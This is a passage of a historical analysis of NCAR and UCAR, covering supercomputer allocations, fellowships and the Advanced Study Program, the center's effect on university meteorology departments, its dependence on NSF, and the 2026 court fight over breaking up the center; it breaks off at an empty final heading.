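For a large request, the panel considers the design of the computing experiment, how efficiently it would use the machine, and how much time is available. The center strongly recommends that applicants start with a small request and use it for test runs, so that they can show how much time they will need. Scientists can also make some smaller requests for Derecho through ACCESS, a national program that offers time on several research computers.

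The published limits for large projects give some idea of how the center divides the machine. CISL, the center's computing laboratory, offered universities up to 500 million core-hours at the spring panel (*March 4th Deadline*, 2026) and the same amount in the fall (*September 18th Deadline*, 2026). For large projects led by its own staff, NCAR offered up to 250 million core-hours in March (NCAR, 2026) and another 250 million in September (NCAR, 2026).

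Universities could receive twice as much time as the staff in these competitions. Their yearly maximum of a billion core-hours equals about 131 days of the whole machine, compared with 65 days for the staff. The rest of the year has to cover small requests, separate allocations for the center's laboratories, projects with the University of Wyoming, and any time when the machine is idle or under repair. The limits give universities a substantial reserved share, but they do not show how much time each group used or that universities get two-thirds of the total.

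The supercomputing center served 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions in a year, according to the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026). That count includes people who used the center's data systems as well as those who used the Derecho supercomputer. It comes from a sworn statement by the center's director in a lawsuit to stop NSF from giving the center to another operator, so he had reason to choose a broad measure of its use. UCAR spends almost $30 million a year on the center, or about $8,000 per researcher, and employs 60 people full time to run it.

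Students and newcomers can get computer time without a grant, and community colleges are eligible as well as research universities. But because demand is so high, university scientists whose funding comes only from another source, such as NASA, generally cannot use Derecho. Research groups in federal agencies normally cannot use the center's computers either. With these limits, the center does not offer the equal access that the University Committee promised in 1958.

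## Visiting scientists, postdoctoral fellows and joint appointments

Shared aircraft and computers were useful only if the field had enough scientists to use them, and it was short of people with doctorates. The center could not award degrees, but UCAR could help students pay for graduate school, and the center could give people who already had doctorates a place to study the atmosphere.

### Graduate fellowships

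The University Committee focused first on graduate students, before the corporation or the center existed. In March 1958 its manpower group reported that NSF could not reserve fellowships for a single field. The group also found that departments could not attract enough qualified students to fill their existing assistantships, so meteorology evidently needed more applicants at least as much as it needed more student funding.

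The group's chairman, Seymour Hess of Florida State, looked for a private donor. The Ford Foundation did not grant fellowships. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation seemed more receptive, but its trustees would need persuading, so the committee told Hess to seek letters of support from prominent scientists. The committee then asked the Sloan Foundation for $45,000 for ten fellowships of $4,000 each, and in January 1959 it sent out 2,500 announcements.

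Fifty-nine people applied, and the committee awarded four fellowships in March 1959. Hallgren does not explain why it awarded fewer than ten, so it is unclear whether it lacked money or good candidates. The committee had also encouraged the American Meteorological Society to send lecturers to colleges to interest students before they chose a graduate field. By January, twelve scientists had agreed to lecture, and fifty colleges had asked for a lecturer.

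UCAR revived the fellowships in 1963 with $20,000 from the Kettering Foundation, making two awards that year and one in 1964. The Max C. Fleischmann Foundation of Nevada, already a donor to HAO, then gave $30,000, which sustained the program through the spring of 1967. In 1968 a Colorado utility company promised $7,500 over three years and IBM gave $500. This was not enough, and in January 1970 the trustees added $15,000 from UCAR's reserves.

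These sums were very small for the founders' goals. Hallgren records seven awards between 1959 and 1964, but the University Committee had wanted at least 40 more doctorates every year. Private donors let UCAR reserve fellowships for atmospheric science, which NSF could not do, but UCAR had to look for new money every few years. The professors had complained about much the same uncertainty in their military contracts.

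### Summer visitors

The planners had wanted visitors to make up about half of the institute's scientists. The first visitors came in the summer of 1961 from universities inside and outside UCAR and from other institutions. Roberts called the program highly effective and said the center's first publications would come from the visitors' work with the permanent staff.

That October a committee under Morris Neiburger of UCLA advised the trustees on joint appointments between the center and universities. It recommended giving the director as much discretion as possible until the center had enough experience to write specific rules, and judging appointments mainly by whether they advanced the atmospheric sciences as a whole. The committee also thought that a visitor should neither gain nor lose by coming. This was a sensible rule for a center owned by universities, because professors would probably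 stay home if they lost income and might not want to return to their universities if they gained too much. The trustees approved a general policy on visiting scientists in October 1962.

Most early visitors stayed for a summer or less, and by 1963 the center wanted longer appointments. A few weeks could be enough for an established scientist who arrived with a problem in mind. Jule Charney spent several weeks at the center in the summer of 1968. Rol Madden, who had joined the staff the previous September, recalled in UCAR's *Staff Notes* (2010) that he worked as Charney's assistant. But a physicist who had never studied the atmosphere could hardly learn the subject and do original research in it in one summer.

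### The Advanced Study Program

In the fall of 1963 the center proposed what became the Advanced Study Program. Senior scholars would give formal lecture-seminars on advanced research topics, introducing younger scientists to a wide range of problems in the atmospheric sciences. The younger scientists would then choose some to study in depth. The center planned about ten one-year appointments annually.

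The program was for people who had recently finished their doctorates and for others who had finished earlier but had little chance to do research. The center also hoped to attract scientists from related fields. A year of broad seminars suited them better than immediate assignment to a specialized project.

Recruiting from other sciences was also the program's most direct way of making the field larger, since a chemist who came for a year and stayed in atmospheric science added to its numbers. A fellowship might make a new meteorologist a better researcher or persuade some to stay in research, but they already had doctorates in the field.

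In October 1963 the trustees authorized Roberts to put Philip Thompson, head of the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences, in charge of the program and, if necessary, to relieve him of the laboratory. Thompson, one of the center's most senior scientists, took over the program, and William Kellogg became the laboratory's director. In 1964, when the center's budget was far below its request, the program could make only three appointments. It made five for 1965 to 1966 and reached the planned ten for 1966 to 1967.

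Hallgren does not break down these eighteen appointments by field, so it is unclear how many of the first fellows came from outside meteorology. UCAR's Evaluation and Goals Committee might have found out, but it left educational work until last, and Hallgren describes no review of the fellowships.

The program held seminars every spring and fall. In 1966 it added summer colloquia, at which invited senior scientists lectured on one subject. The University of Colorado's astro-geophysics department and HAO jointly sponsored several of the colloquia. A colloquium reached many more people than a fellowship could, including graduate students who had not yet chosen what to do after their doctorates.

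In January 1967, Roberts asked the Fleischmann Foundation to pay for a building for the program. Congress and NSF had by then provided no new construction money for the center for three years. The foundation gave $100,000 that spring and later raised its contribution to $125,000. UCAR added $25,000 from its reserve fund, the El Pomar Foundation gave another $25,000, and the building's contractors gave $2,800.

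In 1968 NSF transferred one acre of the mesa to UCAR for the new building and agreed to pay for its upkeep. The government could buy the land back at any time, and after 25 years UCAR would have to hand over both land and building without charge. The fellows moved in during July 1969, along with the office of UCAR's president. Private donors had given the program a home sooner than the federal budget would have.

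### Exchanges with the universities

UCAR used its Venture Fund to start the Rossby Fellowship, a six-month visiting post at the center for a distinguished scientist. The American Meteorological Society approved the idea in 1963. The society would choose the fellow, so the center could not simply use the post for recruiting.

UCAR also had to decide whether its own staff could hold university posts. Several HAO scientists had joint appointments at the University of Colorado until UCAR ended the arrangement on 1 July 1964. Each then worked for either the university or the center, and those who chose the university had the same standing at HAO as visitors from anywhere else. This treated all universities equally but weakened a connection that had given HAO's scientists regular contact with students.

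Six months later Roberts proposed a new kind of appointment that would be open to other universities too. A scientist at the center could become an affiliate professor, with a long-term place on a university's staff and time each year to carry out its duties. The executive committee liked the idea and approved the first appointment in principle, for Patrick Squires at Colorado State University. A committee under Wendell Hewson of the University of Michigan endorsed a more detailed plan in October 1965:

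- Each appointment would last three years.
- The scientist would spend at least one full semester at the university during that time.
- The center would pay half of the scientist's salary for the semester.
- It would pay the full cost of shorter visits, up to six weeks a year.

Roberts had suggested a semester every two years, so the final terms involved slightly less time away from Boulder. The arrangement still helped universities more than an ordinary lecture visit would. A department got a specialist for a semester at roughly half the usual cost, and students could get to know a scientist from the center well enough to work with him later. The center lost the scientist's full-time research for the semester and still paid half his salary, making this one of the clearest cases in which it gave up some research capacity to strengthen teaching elsewhere.

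The center also taught people to use new tools. In the summer of 1965 it held a workshop with NASA and the Weather Bureau to show university scientists the latest data from weather satellites. Its summer courses on research aircraft and computers were still running at the end of the decade. The courses probably helped students at small departments more than those at places like MIT, which had their own computers.

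### What became of the fellows

According to UCAR, the Advanced Study Program had supported close to 500 scientists by 2010, and more than 100 of them, or about one in five, were serving as university faculty. These figures do not show how many of the others worked in government laboratories, at the center itself or outside science.

For the program's fiftieth anniversary, UCAR's *A seedbed of greatness* (2014) made a much larger claim, that more than 500 former fellows "now occupy prominent positions" in the atmospheric sciences. This is hard to believe. Only about 500 people had held the fellowship four years earlier, and the program admitted roughly ten a year, so nearly every former fellow would have had to be still working and prominent. The figure is probably the total number of former fellows, mistaken for the number who had done well.

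The same article quotes former fellows who praise the freedom and mentoring they received. It also quotes Lance Bosart of the University at Albany, who said that organizing a colloquium was difficult for a university and that the center had the resources and experience to do it well. Bosart was not a neutral observer, since he had helped lead one. But his comment still carries some weight because he worked for a university that could have held such events if they were easy, and because he described a specific advantage rather than praising the program in general.

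*Improving Postdoctoral Training Programs through Alumni Perspectives and Experiences* (2024), a study by researchers at the center, provides better evidence. It found that about half of the alumni worked in academia, and that more were changing jobs or pursuing careers elsewhere. The difference from UCAR's one in five may be one of definition, since many academic researchers are not faculty members. The study also found that women felt less supported by their employers than men did, both in their careers and in service work such as mentoring. It concluded that future fellows would need training in leadership, grant writing and project management as well as research.

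Former fellows who work outside academia may still contribute to the field, for example by improving forecasts at a government agency. The number who left atmospheric science altogether would better show whether the founders achieved their aim, but UCAR's totals do not include it.

The center chose fellows for their promise, and many would have had good careers anyway, so even a high rate of success would not prove that the fellowship caused it. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The evidence shows that a substantial number of fellows went on to research careers, but not how many would have been unable to do so without the program.

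### The program in 2026

The program has supported more than 600 postdoctoral scientists, according to NCAR's *Vital, integrated research in Earth system science*, an average of almost ten a year since 1964 and close to the original plan. Appointments now last up to two years and the center takes about seven new fellows a year, so around fourteen could be there at once.

Fellows now include computer scientists, engineers and social scientists as well as physicists, chemists and mathematicians. The program has no research area of its own. NCAR's *Previous ASP Colloquia* describes the program's task as helping the center and the wider field prepare for the future. Graduate students can also come for three to twelve months to work on their theses, and a faculty program supports sabbaticals in both directions between NCAR and universities, much as the affiliate professorships did. For July 2026,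 the center planned a two-week colloquium on hazards that occur together, with travel and living expenses covered for 25 graduate students (NCAR's *2026 EdEc ASP Summer Colloquium* (2026)).

The fellowship's terms changed slightly between the last two application rounds. According to NCAR's *Prospective Applicants* (2025), the center expected to hire about eight fellows, offered $80,480 for the first year, and told fellows to choose their own research directions. In 2026 it expected to hire about seven and raised the first-year stipend to $82,650. It still promised considerable freedom, but it also asked applicants to explain how their work would support "building national resilience," for example against storms, wildfires or extreme heat. Theorists could qualify if their basic research would help people make decisions in the longer term, but the theme favored applicants who could describe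 a practical use in advance. The 1963 program, by contrast, had been designed to let young scientists look around before choosing a problem.

The program's future also depends on the center's future. In December 2025, NSF announced that it intended to restructure the center, and it later asked for ideas about how to run the center's main services. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* included training among those services, but specifically training in modeling and forecasting weather and space weather. Short technical courses could meet that description without any independent fellowships.

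A federal judge gave NCAR's supporters a temporary court victory in June 2026, according to *Why a federal judge handed NCAR’s supporters a (temporary) victory in court* (Paterson and Turner, 2026). In August an environmental group sued to block the center's closure, according to *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (Kusnetz, 2026). Meanwhile the center kept recruiting fellows. It closed applications on 25 October 2026 and promised offers by April 2027. The new fellows would normally start in October 2027 and could stay until the fall of 2029.

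## Did the center strengthen or weaken university departments?

NCAR offered universities fellowships, visiting specialists and free use of its equipment. It also hired from the same small group of scientists as the universities and took money from the same federal agency. In 1958 the University Committee had considered whether an institute would weaken departments by competing with them for funds and people. The committee still favored an institute, and wrote in its first report that the universities were ready to make "initial sacrifices" to establish it. But it warned that the science would suffer if a single center completely dominated research.

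### The fear of losing staff

About half of the country's roughly 300 atmospheric scientists with doctorates worked at universities. If these university scientists had been spread evenly over the seventeen most active universities, each would have had fewer than nine. A department that lost one professor might lose its only specialist in a subject.

The universities also wanted to hire more people. According to Hallgren, fifteen of them described their needs to the committee in March 1958, and their longer-range plans called for another 100 to 125 professional staff. The institute would be recruiting at the same time from the same small supply of new doctorates.

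In April the committee's working group estimated that the institute would have 300 people after five years. Henry Houghton and Morris Neiburger protested that this would strip the universities of professional meteorologists. Horace Byers cut the figure to 200 and pointed out that many of these people would be engineers, electronics technicians and computer staff.

Byers's point about the kind of staff was probably more important than the cut. The committee's June report planned for 100 research scientists and 100 other professionals, plus nonprofessional staff. Eight months later, the Blue Book planned for 550 people, but it did not completely reverse the cut because only 108 of them would be scientists. Most of the others would be technical and support staff, whom the department heads were less worried about losing.

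If all 25 to 30 permanent atmospheric scientists in the Blue Book's plan had come from universities, the institute would have taken between a sixth and a fifth of the university researchers with doctorates. This would have been a serious loss for a few departments but would not have emptied every department.

### Letters to the agencies

The committee also worried about grants. Houghton had heard conflicting funding forecasts from the military that spring. The Office of Naval Research and the Air Force's geophysics directorate thought they might have less money, while Earl Droessler, then at the Defense Department, reported an increase of about 25 percent for basic atmospheric research.

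On 21 July 1958 the universities wrote to the Defense and Commerce departments. They said the most critical risk was that enthusiasm for the institute would lead agencies to reduce their support for university programs. They also feared that the agencies would leave all funding of the field to NSF simply because NSF was expected to pay for the institute.

This would have been disastrous while the military paid for most of the research. NSF would have had to increase its support for university meteorology at least ninefold just to replace the Defense Department's.

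The University Committee on Atmospheric Research printed both replies in the Blue Book. Paul Foote limited the Defense Department's promise to research that served its mission and said that the department encouraged other agencies to support basic research, which was close to what the universities feared. Sinclair Weeks, the secretary of commerce, agreed that basic research at universities had to continue, but wrote that "the details have not yet been worked out." Neither man said how much support his department would give or for how long. The committee reported that the departments had assured it that they appreciated the universities' role, but they had not committed to renewing any contracts.

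NSF's offer was a little more definite. In June, Paul Klopsteg said the agency would substantially support basic atmospheric research in the coming fiscal year if it received good proposals.

### The recruiting complaints of 1961

By 1961 the center was recruiting vigorously, and Hallgren reports that some university department heads were displeased. Her note cites a letter that Seymour Hess of Florida State sent in May to Philip Thompson, the center's associate director. Hess had led the University Committee's work on manpower, so he knew how few meteorologists there were. Hallgren does not quote the letter or name anyone Florida State had lost.

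Not all the early recruits came from university departments, and not all of them stayed at the center. Thompson came from the Air Force. Aksel Wiin-Nielsen joined the scientific staff in 1961 but was at the University of Michigan by 1964. A fair measure of the damage to departments would count the scientists who left universities for the center, minus those who moved the other way. It would also consider how quickly departments filled their vacancies, since a professor's three-year absence could end a student's thesis project even if the department eventually found an equally good replacement.

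### What harm or help would look like

If the center weakened departments, they should have lost professors faster than they could replace them. Their grants should have grown more slowly than grants in similar sciences, and they should have produced fewer new doctorates than those sciences did.

If the center strengthened departments, more universities should have started doctoral programs, and the number of doctorates should have grown faster than in similar sciences. The improvement should have been clearest after 1963 and 1964, when the center's balloon station, computer and aircraft began serving outside scientists. Small departments and those near Boulder should have gained the most.

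If the center made little difference, departments should have kept growing at about their earlier rate, or at the rate of other sciences with similar federal support. National totals could also hide opposite effects on different departments. For example, a small department might have gained a computer while a larger one lost its best theorist.

### Departments and students

The University Committee's 1958 survey is a reasonable baseline, but the later figures are patchy. The table adds UCAR's membership, the center's budget and figures from the National Research Council's *Strategic Guidance for the National Science Foundation's Support of the Atmospheric Sciences* (2007).

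| Measure | Before the center | 1960s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities with doctoral programs | 11, including 4 with meteorology as an option (1958) | 23 in UCAR (1966) | 70 in UCAR (2007) |
| New doctorates a year | 10 (1953–1957) | — | — |
| University researchers with doctorates | About 150 (1958) | — | — |
| Money for university research | $3.5 million at 17 universities (1958) | — | About $114 million in NSF grants, including some outside universities (2003, estimate) |
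| The center's budget | None | $7.8 million for operations (fiscal 1965) | $138 million from all sources (fiscal 2004) |

The most important figures, a yearly count of doctorates and faculty from 1960 to 1975, are missing. They would show whether departments stopped growing while the center was hiring. Without them, the number of doctoral programs is the best measure for the 1960s.

Fourteen institutions planned the center, but the Academy committee had already counted 22 universities teaching meteorology in some form in 1958. UCAR counted 20 to 25 interested institutions in 1962. The two counts used different definitions and show no clear increase.

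The universities that joined UCAR later are better evidence. In 1958 the Academy committee listed Minnesota, Texas and Utah among universities that taught meteorology but did not offer a doctorate in it. By April 1965 UCAR had admitted all three under a rule that required a continuing commitment to doctoral work. Three of the nine universities that joined between 1964 and 1966 were in Colorado, which is consistent with the center helping its neighbors most. But the University of Colorado's program had grown out of the High Altitude Observatory before the center existed, so even in Colorado the center was not solely responsible for stronger departments.

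The number of students also grew in the long run. Judging by the Academy committee's figures, the eleven leading universities had roughly 220 to 260 graduate students in meteorology in the mid-1950s, 70 or 80 of them working toward doctorates. The National Research Council found in 2007 that NSF's atmospheric research grants had supported an average of 570 graduate students a year over the previous decade, more than half of all those enrolled in atmospheric science departments. The departments clearly survived the center's arrival, but half a century of growth in American universities could account for much of the increase.

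### Grants beside the center's budget

University grants increased while NSF was setting up the center. Physics Today's *What the National Center for Atmospheric Research means to the atmospheric sciences* (2026) cites former NSF historian George Mazuzan, who found that the number of universities receiving grants for meteorology or atmospheric science rose sixfold from 1958 to 1962. The total money awarded grew by more than 150 percent between 1959 and 1963.

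This is evidence against the fear that funders would neglect the universities once they had an institute to support. But the figures probably cover only NSF's grants, and if so, they leave out most of the money. NSF supplied only a small part of the field's funding in 1958, so its grants could grow very quickly without making up for a modest cut in military contracts. The universities had estimated that they would need $7.4 million a year from all sources within three to five years, and the percentages do not show whether they got it.

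The center's budget grew even faster, from $500,000 in fiscal 1960. For fiscal 1963 the center requested $7 million, including construction and equipment, after NSF had trimmed the request from $9 million. By fiscal 1965 the center took a very large share of NSF's money for atmospheric research, and its operating funds alone were more than twice what the seventeen universities had received for such research in 1958.

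Four decades later, NSF was spending roughly four dollars on the center for every five it spent on atmospheric sciences grants, according to an estimate based on National Research Council figures. In 2003 NSF's atmospheric sciences division made about 300 new grants, mostly to university scientists, averaging $127,000 a year for three years. With about 900 grants running at once, the division would have been spending about $114 million a year on them. The center received $138 million in fiscal 2004, about two-thirds of it, or around $92 million, from NSF.

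Some of the center's $92 million paid for aircraft, computers and software that university scientists used, so the money was not simply a loss to them. Still, a professor whose proposal NSF had rejected could reasonably ask whether the center needed so much. NSF's atmospheric sciences division funded about 300 of 800 proposals in 2003, or 38 percent, compared with about 28 percent for NSF as a whole. This success rate does not suggest that the center had left unusually little money for grants in its field, although the average atmospheric grant was slightly smaller than the NSF average and scientists who expect rejection may not apply.

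### Would departments have grown anyway?

Federal spending on science rose rapidly after Sputnik, so departments would probably have grown even without the center. Their number was already rising before it opened, and Lewis's count averages about one new department a year.

The center's equipment also seems unlikely to explain the increase in grants, because most of the growth Mazuzan reports came before August 1963, when the balloon station began full operation, and all of it came before the center had an aircraft for outside users. The campaign for the center may have contributed. The same scientists asked for an institute and for larger university grants, and in the summer of 1958 NSF announced that it would expand its support for university research. The proposed institute may have drawn officials' attention to a neglected field, but they could have responded with grants alone.

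The University of Oklahoma shows how the prospect of a center could encourage a department. According to Lewis, the university became interested in meteorology partly because NSF considered Norman as a site for the institute in 1959. The university offered its north campus. It did not get the institute, but in February 1960 it offered Walter Saucier a professorship, and he built a program there with Air Force students and NSF research money. The Weather Bureau's severe storms laboratory came to Norman in 1963.

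Oklahoma's program then had serious trouble keeping faculty, which Lewis attributes to problems within the university. In 1964 the program lost its affiliation with engineering physics, and the geology and geography departments opposed its admission to the College of Arts and Sciences. It became part of the College of Engineering, where a new dean put it under environmental engineering. Saucier left in 1969, and the department recovered after hiring three professors in 1972. A national count of faculty would not show whether a department's losses came from internal problems like these or from the center's recruiting.

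Oceanography offers a possible comparison because, by Roberts's account, its scientists had rejected a single national laboratory. Both fields needed expensive equipment and had the support of Academy committees in the late 1950s. If oceanography departments had grown much faster than meteorology departments during the 1960s, that would suggest the center had held meteorology back, whereas if they had grown more slowly, the center would look more useful.

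But oceanographers already had large institutions of their own, so their situation was different from that of meteorologists without a center. The two fields were also developing differently before 1960. At Texas A&M, where one department taught both subjects, Saucier attracted more meteorology students in the mid-1950s while the number studying oceanography fell. To allow for such differences, a fair comparison would need figures on doctorates, faculty and federal money in both fields from before 1958. Roberts's recollection includes none of these figures. It shows that scientists in a similar field thought they could manage without a single national laboratory, but not whether their students and departments did better as a result.

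### The universities and the center's models

Later judgments of the center are mostly favorable. The National Research Council's committee called it "highly successful" in advancing knowledge and providing resources to other scientists. In February, UW–Madison (2026) told NSF that its teaching had benefited greatly from the center's resources. Wisconsin was a founding member of UCAR, and its scientists were responding to a plan to restructure the center, so they had reason to stress its value. They knew firsthand the services they used, but could only guess how their department might have developed with a share of the center's budget.

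Physics Today's account is generally sympathetic to the center, but it describes an inherent tension in its creation, because the center's scientists would compete with university scientists for the same talent and federal money. The account names no professor who lost a grant to the center, but it shows that the competition extended beyond NSF. Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist at the center, had to apply to other federal agencies as his work outgrew the money the center could give him. In fiscal 2004, about a third of the center's funding came from sources other than NSF. The universities had worried in 1958 that other agencies would send their money to the institute. Some eventually did, though that money might not otherwise have gone to a university.

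Computer modeling of the atmosphere shows how the center could both limit and help university departments. In the 1960s the main American groups developing these models were at NCAR, UCLA and a Weather Bureau laboratory. Physics Today explains that NSF could concentrate its money in a few places instead of paying half a dozen or more university laboratories to build their own models. This probably gave other departments less chance to develop a global model and train students in the process. It also spared them from rewriting their programs every few years as computers changed.

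The center later gave universities the code and manuals for its Community Climate Model, so professors could test their ideas without employing a software engineer. A department might do more research this way but be less able to build its own tools. Whether this strengthened the department depends on what it wanted to teach.

In other cases the center and a university built the model together. In an account UCAR published in 2010, Richard Anthes, then its president, recalled that he and his colleagues developed five generations of a regional weather model at Penn State and NCAR with many students. He was not a neutral witness, but students who help write a model learn much more about how it works than those who only run it.

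The available figures show that the field kept growing after the center opened and that more universities took up doctoral work. The worst fear of 1958, that the center would take too many meteorologists from the universities for the field to grow, did not come true. But Hess's complaint shows that recruiting caused friction, and individual departments may have suffered. There is no good evidence that departments as a whole grew faster because of the center, or that they would have grown more slowly if NSF had spent the same money on grants.

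## Dependence on one federal funder, 1963 to 2026

NSF paid for nearly all of the center's work, so it could decide how to divide its spending between the center and university grants. The universities had not planned this dependence. According to Hallgren, members of the University Committee generally thought it undesirable to get all their government support from one agency when they met in Washington in May 1958. Six years later UCAR made this its policy.

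### From a 10 percent limit to a single source

In April 1963, at Roberts's request, the trustees decided that UCAR would not ask federal agencies other than NSF for more than about 10 percent of what NSF gave the center. The limit lasted only a year. It was hard to apply because the agencies' budgets ran on different cycles, and the trustees began to debate it as NSF's funding fell short.

Roberts wanted the center to rely on NSF even more. He thought it would be safer with the strong support of one agency than with partial support from several, none of which would take full responsibility for it. He also argued that having its own line in one agency's budget would reduce the center's competition with the universities for individual research project funding.

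In April 1964 the trustees agreed to a policy of single-source funding, under which NSF alone would pay for the center's routine research and facilities. UCAR could still make separate arrangements with other agencies for special items.

The history of Roberts's own observatory, HAO, supported his first argument. In the fall of 1957 HAO heard unofficially that the Air Force would sharply reduce its research spending. HAO had other sponsors, but it depended on the Air Force for its solar research and for an expedition to observe an eclipse in the South Pacific. Its trustees kept building the expedition's equipment and hoped the funding would continue. By the end of October, after widespread protests from scientists and the launch of Sputnik, the Air Force had promised to continue its support.

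The argument about competition was weaker. A separate budget line meant the center's scientists would not apply for the same grants as professors, but NSF still had to pay for both. A single line was also easy to cut, as the House Appropriations Committee had shown in 1959.

The exception allowed projects like the center's work for NASA, which had hired it in 1963, before the new policy, to fly scientific balloons. In 1964 NASA also hired it to build a coronagraph for a solar satellite. NASA canceled the satellite in late 1965, then asked the center to propose adapting the instrument for a crewed Apollo spacecraft. NSF was already paying for HAO's routine operations, which gave the observatory the kind of stability Roberts had wanted, so the cancellation endangered only one project.

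### Requests and awards in the 1960s

NSF's support was steady, but it was much smaller than the center had asked for.

| Fiscal year | Request | Final amount | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | $7 million | $5 million | 29 percent |
| 1964 | $11 million | $9 million | 18 percent |
| 1965, without the computer | $13.6 million | $7.8 million | 43 percent |

The 1964 figures include construction, so they are not directly comparable with those for 1965. The 1965 figures leave out the large computer, which NSF refused to fund.

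Although NSF had taken full responsibility for the center, some cuts were outside its control. Congress did not pass the 1963 appropriation until late 1962, several months into the fiscal year. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed agencies' budget requests for the president, made the 1964 cut. NSF agreed to try to restore the money but failed.

The cuts of 1963 and 1964 came before the single-source policy, so the policy did not cause them. The old 10 percent limit would have allowed about $780,000 from other agencies in fiscal 1965, too little to cover the $5.8 million shortfall in the center's operating budget. To fill that gap, UCAR would have needed one or two more large sponsors, whose budgets would have gone through the same Bureau and Congress.

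The center still grew, and its allocation for fiscal 1966, $10.32 million, was about twice that of three years earlier. But it had to severely reduce its plans for the mesa laboratory, and HAO's staff stayed on the University of Colorado campus because the new building had no room for them. In late 1966 the center also gave up a planned balloon-launching shelter in Texas. Engineers had estimated the cost at a little over $1 million, but the lowest bid was $1.46 million.

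### Looser controls and later agreements

The 1960 contract expired on 31 May 1965, and NSF extended it for about a year while it drafted a new one. The new contract, which ran for five years from 1 July 1966, was similar to the first, but NSF would now approve general policies and procedures more than specific actions. UCAR therefore gained more freedom to run the center soon after deciding to depend on NSF.

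By 2026 UCAR was running the center under a cooperative agreement, a form of federal assistance in which an agency funds an outside organization for a public purpose. The center was legally a federally funded research and development center, a type that agencies create to meet long-term research needs they cannot meet as well with existing resources. UCAR had been its only operator since 1960.

Funders other than NSF had grown to provide about a third of NCAR's money by fiscal 2004, far more than the 10 percent the trustees had once allowed. But NSF was still the main sponsor and the only one that could decide who ran the center.

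NSF paid to build the supercomputing center in Wyoming, which opened in 2012, through a 2010 agreement with UCAR. Several Wyoming organizations, including the University of Wyoming, joined as partners. According to the US District Court for the District of Colorado, UCAR held title to the center and had sole responsibility for operating it. But the agreements allowed NSF to tell UCAR to transfer ownership, and one of them mentioned the University of Wyoming as a possible recipient.

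### The plan to break up the center

In November 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the successor to the Bureau of the Budget, began considering how to break up the center. A memo of 19 November proposed making some research facilities, including the Wyoming supercomputer, independent or moving them into existing organizations. NSF would first ask the public and other agencies for information.

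On 16 December the office's director, Russell Vought, announced on social media that NSF "will be breaking up" the center and would move "any vital activities" elsewhere. Nobody had told UCAR or the center beforehand. In its first public response, UCAR could refer only to "reports" of the proposal (UCAR, 2025).

Vought called the center a source of "climate alarmism," according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Trump administration's targeting of Colorado climate research lab*. Internal messages at NSF and Vought's office also contained concerns about UCAR's diversity programs and the use of its research to support climate policies.

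NSF described the plan as a restructuring and said it remained committed to weather modeling and to research and forecasting on space weather, meaning disturbances from the sun. In January 2026 it invited proposals for running the center's services more efficiently and at lower cost. It was considering the supercomputer and two research aircraft separately, and was also looking for new owners for the mesa laboratory.

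There is a reasonable case for letting NSF make such changes. An elected administration may change research priorities, and an agency that pays for a facility should be able to reconsider who runs it. The agreements for the Wyoming facility expressly allowed a transfer, and the University of Wyoming was already a partner. NSF also planned to move only the operation and maintenance of the computers, while the research that used them stayed with the center. But that plan made the objections to UCAR's climate research a poor reason for the transfer, because the same scientists would continue that research after another organization took over the computers.

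### The dispute over the supercomputer

NSF had asked for responses by 13 March, but on 12 February it wrote to the center's director, Everette Joseph, that it "has decided to transfer stewardship" of the Wyoming facility. It told the center to coordinate with a new operator and revise its budget and plans, and prohibited UCAR and the center from commenting publicly on the restructuring without NSF's approval. An NSF program director replied "Because NSF has said so" when Joseph and UCAR's leaders asked the reason for the transfer at a meeting in March.

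UCAR sued NSF and other federal agencies on 16 March (UCAR, 2026). In April it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the transfer while the case continued. UCAR argued in its motion that the agencies had no authority to order the transfer, had not followed a valid procedure, and were retaliating against Colorado (UCAR, 2026).

The retaliation claim concerned Tina Peters, a former Colorado county clerk in prison for crimes related to the 2020 election. President Trump had tried to pardon her and wanted Governor Jared Polis to release her. On 15 December, the day before Vought's announcement, Trump attacked Polis for refusing. A senior White House official then said Coloradans might be better served by a governor willing to work with the president. In the same week, the Department of Transportation canceled $109 million in grants for projects in the state, according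 to Wyoming Public Media (2026).

NSF argued that it had not made a final decision, so a court should wait. It said that UCAR might have misinterpreted NSF officials' statements, and that UCAR was still running the facility under an agreement that remained in force. NSF added that no other operator had yet sent an actionable proposal, and that it would have to evaluate any it received. The University of Wyoming filed a brief opposing the injunction, arguing that UCAR's contracts could pass to the university along with the facility.

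### The ruling of June 2026

Judge R. Brooke Jackson granted the injunction on 1 June. He found that NSF had already made its decision and was carrying it out, even though it had not formally chosen the new operator. He also found that the decision was probably unlawful because NSF had not explained it and had ignored its own process for considering public comments. NSF received about 2,500 responses, most of which, by UCAR's account, arrived after the February letter, and it admitted that it had not yet properly considered them.

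Judge Jackson did not decide whether the government's objections to UCAR's climate research and diversity programs could justify the transfer. Axios' *Judge blocks NCAR lab transfer* (2026) notes that NSF had not made those arguments in court. Jackson wrote that he could not uphold a decision on grounds the agency had never given, and that the evidence did not connect the objections to the transfer.

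He also thought the timing suggested that retaliation had played some part. The November memo shows that officials were considering the breakup almost a month before the president attacked Polis in December, so that quarrel probably did not produce the idea. It could still have affected when and how quickly the administration acted, especially since the president had been pressing Polis for months.

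The injunction prohibited NSF from taking any of the Wyoming facility's "rights, resources, or responsibilities" away from UCAR or the center. It did not cover the mesa laboratory, the aircraft or the rest of the research program, and it did not permanently bar NSF from changing the operator. The judge acknowledged that NSF might have reached the same decision if it had read the comments first.

The judge based the injunction partly on harm that had already occurred. Eight people had left the center's computing laboratory between December and April, at least half of them citing uncertainty about the future. Another 16 had left other UCAR laboratories and facilities, and nine had resigned from a division that runs programs for the wider scientific community. These 33 departures were a small share of UCAR's staff of close to 1,400 (Henson, 2026, *The Future Of NCAR Remains Highly Uncertain*).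 But UCAR expected each replacement to take between six months and three years to recruit and train, and three vacancies in one group had already reduced the help available to the supercomputer's users. Stopping the transfer could not bring these people back, which supports the warning in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* (Waldman, 2026) that the damage might already be done.

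### The position in December 2026

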